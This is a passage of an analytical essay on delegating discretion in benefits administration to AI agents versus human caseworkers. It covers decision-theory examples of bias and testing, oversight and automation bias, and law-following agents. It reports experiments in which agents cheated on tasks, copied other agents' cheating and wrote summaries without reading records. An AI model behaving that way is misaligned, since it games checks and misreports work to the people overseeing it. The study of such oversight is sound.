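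Caseworkers and AI agents both have limited attention, but in different ways. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page points out that agents can work for longer than people and take in large amounts of information at once. They also have no queue of claimants, so the agents that wrote summaries without reading the records weren't coping with an unmanageable workload in Lipsky's sense. Their difficulty seems to be that a long record of earlier work can outweigh a short instruction. Smaller caseloads would help caseworkers but might not help an agent that had inherited a misleading file.

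Measured targets can mislead AI agents much as a monthly quota misled the investigators Ridgway described. In Vaid's experiments, agents cheated far more often after reading a single sentence about how the system would accept their work, even though the rule against cheating was still in their instructions.

Officials and AI agents are also both influenced by what their colleagues do. New officials take on the habits of experienced ones, and people break rules more readily after seeing others do so with approval. An agency can't erase what an official has learned from her colleagues, but it can replace an agent with a fresh copy that has never seen other agents' work. This helps only if the agency also cleans up the shared files, where the new copy would otherwise see that work.

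Young and colleagues list tiredness and emotional shocks among the reasons an official's decisions vary, and software has neither. An agent's behaviour can get worse over a long task, much as a tired official's might, but a rest would not help the agent because its record of the task would be just as long afterwards.

Career incentives don't apply to AI agents either, since an agent has no promotion or pension to lose. Even so, copying in that experiment fell from 96% to 68% when a note told agents that an auditor had penalised the cheater. The agents also read in the note that the acceptance had been reversed, so the penalty may have had no effect. If it did have an effect, the agents were responding to a description of punishment, perhaps because they had learned from human writing how people react to punishment.

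Professional duty is harder to compare between people and AI agents. A nurse or social worker learns standards from her profession, is accountable to colleagues for meeting them, and can lose her licence for breaking them. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test, as a conscientious professional would. Its training may explain this, but no profession sets or enforces the standard it followed, and the developer could change the behaviour in the next version.

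Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that AI systems in public administration often resemble indifferent street-level bureaucrats, and that using them can make an agency's moral outlook too uniform. Buyl and colleagues found some support for the worry about uniformity. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from three different companies, ranked many principles similarly. An agency that bought agents from several suppliers might therefore get less variety than it expected.

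Other parts of the comparison are only an analogy. A caseworker who shirks has a motive, but Kozachek and Srivastava make no claim about what their agents intended, and an agent that writes nothing saves itself no effort. Supervision also differs, because nobody can sit in on every interview a caseworker conducts, while the researchers recorded every step their agents took. An agent's freedom would come less from being unobserved than from the work it takes to check what it wrote.

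*Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (2023) argues that algorithms don't exercise discretion, and that the danger of automation is that it restricts the discretion of the people around it. On that view, discretion requires a person who can commit to a decision and answer for it. Calling an AI agent's choices discretion would then mislead anyone who wants to know whom to blame for a wrong decision. This matters less to someone predicting what a claimant will receive, because the agent's instructions still allow it to treat him in several ways.

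The delegation models are also harder to apply to agents. They assume a steady bias, which lets the department choose a spending ceiling to suit it. An agent's bias could change with the wording of its instructions, the files it inherits or the work of the agents around it. A ceiling that suited the agent in testing might then be wrong a month later, even if nobody had changed the AI model.

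## How much discretion should an automated agent be given?

The caseworker who always paid £50 too much was fairly easy to plan for because her department knew her bias. Classic delegation models also assume that whoever delegates knows the agent's bias, but *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is unrealistic for AI systems.

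### An agent whose bias nobody knows

Suppose the department lets an agent award the money for work clothes, tools and fares, under the same assumptions as in the caseworker's example. If the agent always overpays by *b*, in units of £100, the loss is *b*².

If the department doesn't know *b*, it has to average *b*² over all the values it thinks possible. Let *m* be the bias it expects and *s* the standard deviation, which measures its uncertainty. The average of *b*² is *m*² + *s*², so uncertainty about the bias adds as much to the department's expected loss as an expected bias of the same size. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models people who can leave a choice to generative AI, and the expected loss from the AI's bias also depends on the average squared bias.

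For example, the agent might be equally likely to be unbiased or to overpay everyone by £100. Both *m* and *s* are then 0.5, so the department loses 0.5 on average if it gives the agent full discretion. That is twice the loss from the caseworker, whose bias was known to be 0.5, and more than the department would lose by paying everyone £200. The table shows what the department could do instead.

| What the department does | Average loss |
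|---|---|
| Gives the untested agent full discretion | 0.500 |
| Pays everyone £200 | 0.333 |
| Gives the untested agent the best ceiling, £229 | 0.215 |
| Tests the agent, then gives it full discretion if it is unbiased and pays everyone £200 if it is not | 0.167 |

Testing doesn't make the agent any better. It helps because the department can withhold discretion from an agent that fails.

Real tests leave some doubt about the agent's bias. If the department expects a bias of £30 with a standard deviation of £60, full discretion would lose 0.09 + 0.36, or 0.45. If tests leave the expected bias at £30 but reduce the standard deviation to £20, the loss falls to 0.13, and full discretion becomes much better than a flat payment. If the tests instead show a bias of about £80 with the same standard deviation, full discretion would lose 0.68.

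The department could also subtract £80 from every award, which would reduce the loss to *s*², or 0.04. This wouldn't work with a human caseworker, because she would learn to ask for more. An agent with no information about the correction would have no reason to do this, though it might if the files it read described it.

The department may know only that the bias lies between zero and some maximum. He and colleagues show that the rule with the smallest worst-case loss is then the one designed for an agent with the maximum bias. A test that rules out the largest biases is therefore useful even if it reveals nothing else.

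A good result on one task doesn't justify discretion over others. Herrmann and colleagues prove that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if the agent's values almost perfectly match her own. For particular tasks, she can delegate to a considerably misaligned agent if it knows more than she does, as people do when they use a financial adviser whose fees they dislike. An agent that awards clothing money well might therefore be unfit to impose sanctions. Herrmann and colleagues also consider an agent's "reach", the options available to it. An agent that could write to every employer in the region at once would face choices that no caseworker has had, so the department's old records could not show how it would handle them.

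### Stakes, reversals and shared errors

The formula treats an overpayment of £50 and an underpayment of £50 as equally bad, although a claimant who gets too little may be unable to buy the boots he needs to start work. It also ignores the overall size of the losses. If every loss were ten times as large, the ranking in the table would stay the same, but testing would be ten times as valuable. A department should therefore spend much more on testing an agent that recommends sanctions than on testing one that pays bus fares.

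Some mistakes are also easier to undo than others. The department can top up a low award the following week, but a man whose benefit it wrongly cancels may lose his home before anyone reviews his case. The department could reduce this risk by letting the agent grant help but not refuse it. Even then, claimants might later have to repay money the agent should not have given them, and repayment demands ruined many Dutch families.

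The formula also gives the same result for one agent as for a hundred caseworkers. If half the caseworkers were unbiased and half overpaid by £100, the average loss would be close to 0.5 every year. A single agent would repeat its mistakes, as Robodebt did, so the loss would be either 0 every year or 1 every year.

A department can limit this danger by giving the agent only some of the cases. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, model a decision-maker who does not know whether an AI wants to help or to harm. In their basic case, she can limit the harm only by restricting how much of the population the AI can influence, which also limits the possible benefit. If the agent in the example handled 5% of claims and all other claimants got £200, the average loss would be 0.317 with an unbiased agent and 0.367 with a biased one, so the department would risk little while it learned which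 kind it had.

### Five ways to divide the work

The department can choose among several arrangements between a fixed rule and full authority. The table shows how each would apply to the benefits office and what it might require.

| Agent's authority | Example | Testing on old cases | Logging and sampling | Reasons and appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Pays £200 to everyone who has a job interview | Compare the result with the law for each kind of case | Log the version of the rule; check a few cases of each kind | Cite the rule; appeal to someone who can make an exception |
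| Bounded choice | Awards between £100 and £229 | Measure bias overall and for different groups | Log the facts used; sample awards at the ceiling | Explain the amount; appeal to an official who can exceed the ceiling |
| Recommendation | Suggests an amount to an official, who decides | Compare officials' decisions with and without the agent | Log the suggestion, the decision and the files the official opened; sample cases where they agreed | The official gives her own reasons; appeal to someone who has not seen the suggestion |
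| Referral | Decides ordinary claims and sends unusual ones to an official | Include known unusual cases and count how many it misses | Log why it referred a case or did not; sample cases it kept | Explain the decision; let the claimant ask for an official |
| Full authority | Decides awards and sanctions and carries them out | All of the above, plus rare cases and attempts to deceive it | Log every action, monitor constantly, and be able to stop it | Explain every decision; appeal to an independent official who can reverse it and compensate the claimant |

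An agent that matches past decisions in a test may be copying officials' prejudices, so several officials should decide some of the old cases again without seeing the original results. An agent could also approve the usual share of claims while approving the wrong people. In a similar example from Fudenberg and Liang, a doctor knows that a treatment works for 40% of patients. An AI predicts that it works for two-thirds of a group that makes up 60% of patients, and for nobody else. This prediction fits the average she knows, but the treatment might actually work only for the people outside that group.

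Having the agent refer unusual cases to an official saves the most staff time for its risk, but only if the agent recognises those cases. Suppose 500 of 10,000 claims are unusual, and the agent refers 600 claims, including 400 of the unusual ones. It keeps 9,400 claims, of which 100, or about 1%, should have gone to an official. An auditor who checks 100 of the 9,400 at random has a 34% chance of finding none of the missed claims. If she checks 300, the chance falls to 4%.

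In the benefits office, the agent could decide clothing awards within set limits, because mistakes are small and the department can correct them. It could also accept excuses for missed meetings, but should refer any it would not accept to an official. Officials should keep deciding sanctions, at least until the department has good evidence about the agent's mistakes. Whether this arrangement protects claimants depends on how well officials judge the agent's work.

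### Do people catch the agent's mistakes?

Human reviewers often do not use a model's advice well. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model's score failed to make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them, because people anchored on the number. It also cites a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. Reviewers can also stop using good advice. Judges in Kentucky changed their decisions in response to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their earlier habits.

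Automation bias, or excessive reliance on a machine's output, varies with who is reviewing. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that reported it and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks that fitted their work, while many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the outcome and were paid to finish quickly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with people at West Point, the US military academy. The public switched to a wrong answer on an AI's advice at a rate of 9.0%, compared with 3.9% at West Point. The experiment did not measure how often people overlook something the AI has also missed.

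The effort of making a correction also affects whether people make it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. This may help explain why Polish job counsellors, who had to justify each change in writing, rarely changed their program's result.

Review by officials can add mistakes. Suppose an agent decides 500 of 10,000 cases wrongly. If officials catch 60% of these but wrongly change 2% of the correct decisions, the total falls to 390. If they catch only 40% and wrongly change 4%, it rises to 680. A department could find out whether review helps by having officials decide some cases without seeing the agent's recommendation, and by including a few recommendations that it knows to be wrong.

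Niu (2026) argues in *The Chancellor Trap* that officials come to ratify decisions instead of making them when approving a polished draft takes less effort than checking the record. His examples include the Tang emperors of China, who used eunuchs as messengers because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports an emperor saw first. An agent that summarises a claimant's file could have a similar influence, since an official who reads only the summary can't tell what it omits.

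Niu also found that countries with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures between 2016 and 2024, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries. He suggests that such governments absorb failures before the public sees them. But they may have fewer failures to begin with, and his data can't show which explanation is right.

Many agencies are not organised to watch an agent after they approve it. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from six federal, state and municipal agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Separate units for matters such as data protection and cybersecurity could veto a project, but became involved only at particular events, such as the introduction of a new kind of data or the start of a new stage of deployment. Officials did not generally treat oversight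 as continuous once a system was in use. Some project teams scaled back their plans before showing them to these units, to avoid a long dispute.

Schmitz and colleagues conclude that the departments using agents should do much of the daily oversight, with some central coordination. That makes sense, because a benefits caseworker is more likely than a data protection officer to notice a strange award. But the six officials they interviewed also said that staff outside digital units had heavy workloads and few technical skills, and saw such duties as a burden. Overloaded caseworkers would probably ration their checking as they ration their other work. The sample is small, and all six officials had taken an AI course that one of the researchers coordinated, so they may have been more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues.

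An official who signs 300 recommendations in a working day has about 90 seconds for each, but she may still be blamed when one is wrong. Schmitz and Bryson's three conditions for using AI in government would rule out this arrangement. Agencies must keep clear and fair lines of human accountability, staff must be able to verify that the system works correctly, and AI must not weaken an agency's legitimacy or its ability to provide long-term stability. The people held accountable need real discretion as well as something to lose. An AI can't take their place, because penalties deter people partly through lasting aversions, which a developer can delete from a machine.

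Schmitz and Bryson think staff can meet the second condition without understanding a model's inner workings. For example, if an AI lists the contradictions between two documents, an official can check the list against the documents. She would find it much harder to verify an AI's judgment that a man is ready for work.

### Agents that obey too well

An agent that did exactly what the executive wanted would create a different problem. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the Oval Office giving orders "and nothing will happen". *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) uses this story to argue that the main limit on presidents' control of their officials has been practical. Under the theory of the unitary executive, which the Supreme Court increasingly accepts, the president must control all executive power, but no president could supervise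 nearly three million employees.

Rozenshtein thinks AI could make such control feasible. A government could train a model on a president's speeches, orders and posts, and use it to check every memo and recommendation against his likely preferences. Even the most diligent presidents have had time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, but the model could predict the president's opinion on smaller matters such as wetland permits or organic labelling. The president could occasionally check a few of these predictions to keep the model accurate.

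Using a model to predict what a minister might want would remove the limits on attention that Simon described, but it would not settle goals that nobody has settled. The model would produce an answer about a claimant who delivers takeaways even if the minister had never thought about such a case, and staff would treat that prediction as the minister's decision.

Full enforcement could also make old laws harsher. According to Rozenshtein, the US Congress set severe penalties on the assumption that prosecutors and agencies would concentrate on serious cases. Suppose the penalty for missing a meeting is £200, and caseworkers impose it on 100 of every 1,000 people who miss one, taking £20,000 in total. An agent that imposed it every time would take £200,000 under the same law. Parliament would have to reduce the penalty to £20 to keep the total the same. Rozenshtein does not measure how far legislators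 allowed for selective enforcement, and some penalties may be harsh because legislators wanted them to be.

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, DiNapoli (2026) replies that the bigger change would come from sending information upwards. A single model in the Oval Office could draw on every department's data and advise the president directly. This might reduce the filtering that occurs as reports pass through many levels, but DiNapoli warns that a model inclined to flatter its user could create an echo chamber at the top of government.

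Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, describe civil servants as ballast, whose numbers and continuity make government slow to change direction. A president who wants to redirect a welfare programme has to persuade or replace thousands of people. If AI ran the programme, changing a single instruction could make it favour one group over another.

*Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter, 2026) lists some safeguards that could be lost if AI agents replaced human officials. Officials may refuse an unlawful order because of their principles, or because a later administration could prosecute them. They also expose abuses, as when people inside the government spoke up about the torture at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, but developers would normally build government AI to keep secrets. Agents could also act before a court had time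 to stop them, or hide that they were working for the government.

The arithmetic of Oakland's clearances also helps show why refusal is valuable. Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 officials, and each independently has a 5% chance of refusing or reporting it. The chance that at least one will object is 64%. If 20 copies of the same agent do the work and always behave alike, the chance is 5%. Real officials influence one another, and an executive can replace those who refuse, so the human safeguard is weaker than this calculation suggests. Still, one person who talks to a journalist may be enough to expose an abuse.

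### Is human resistance worth keeping?

Closer control can make government more democratic. If voters elect a minister who promised to simplify benefits, officials who stall until the next election are defeating the voters' choice. Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could let new leaders carry out their voters' wishes faster, and O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter see significant benefits in helping a president carry out his policies. But voters also elect legislators, whose statutes bind the executive, so an agent that helps a minister evade a statute does not make her more accountable. Voters also did not choose the opinions that a model attributes to her on subjects she has never mentioned.

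Human officials have also carried out many unlawful or cruel orders. Australian officials kept Robodebt running after lawyers warned that its method did not fit the law. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter cite the My Lai massacre in Vietnam as an abuse that came to light because somebody spoke up, but soldiers did the killing and most of those present did not refuse. Schmitz and Bryson warn that a strong bureaucracy can help a new government with evil aims change a country's direction quickly.

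Officials' resistance can also be unjust. The freedom to refuse unlawful orders also allowed American housing administrators to resist civil rights rules, so how well this safeguard works depends on the officials' consciences.

O'Keefe (2026) argues in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* that a wicked official can do only limited damage, while one AI system might eventually do the work of a whole bureaucracy. That is a good reason to demand more from the system than from any one official. The experiments in which agents drifted from their goals or copied one another's cheating suggest that perfect obedience is still some way off. But unreliability would be a poor safeguard against unlawful orders, because agents could fail to carry out lawful ones just as easily.

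### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Governments could try to build agents that refuse illegal orders. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that agents in high-stakes government work should be loyal to their principals only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". The law would give agents duties but not necessarily any rights. Language models can read statutes and reason about them directly, whereas earlier writers assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code.

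*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) suggests that Congress should pay for government AI agents only if tests show that they obey the law. This would also help where the law gives victims no remedy. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues imagine a warden who forges a doctor's note to deny a prisoner his medicine, which permanently damages his sight. The prisoner could sue a human warden, and the state would probably pay the damages. He could not sue an AI agent that did the same, because it is not a legal person, and in some states he could not sue the state either, so only preventing the act would protect him.

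The main difficulty is deciding whose interpretation of the law the agent should follow. If it relied on its own, it might reach an eccentric conclusion and apply it to everyone. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but many rules that bind the executive never reach a court. The developers would also have to stop it from counting on a bribed judge or a presidential pardon. In the United States, the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. An agent that had to accept them would offer little protection against a president who deliberately misread the law.

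An agent that accepted the Australian department's view of the law would have continued with Robodebt, while one that predicted how the courts would rule might have refused. In the Dutch benefits scandal, predicting the courts would not have helped, because the highest administrative court upheld the ruinous repayment rule until October 2019.

Relying on courts could also concentrate power. If every government agent followed the latest ruling, a single judge could change how all of them behaved overnight. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that panels of randomly chosen judges should hear such disputes first. A mistaken panel would still affect every agent, but a judge with unusual views would find it harder to steer them all.

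O'Keefe also expects clever agents to be good at finding loopholes, which they can exploit while still following the law. He therefore proposes that Congress approve each major use of AI in sensitive work such as prosecutions and domestic intelligence. Legislators could then examine a particular system instead of trying to write rules for everything it might do. He acknowledges that Congress is gridlocked and lacks technical staff, so the requirement could delay useful systems for years.

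In the benefits office, the department could combine this idea with referral. If an order appeared to conflict with a statute, the agent would stop and send the order, with its reasons for stopping, to an official whom the minister could not dismiss. This would delay some lawful orders. The official would also need enough time to read the statute herself, or she would soon be approving whatever the agent or the minister's lawyers sent her.
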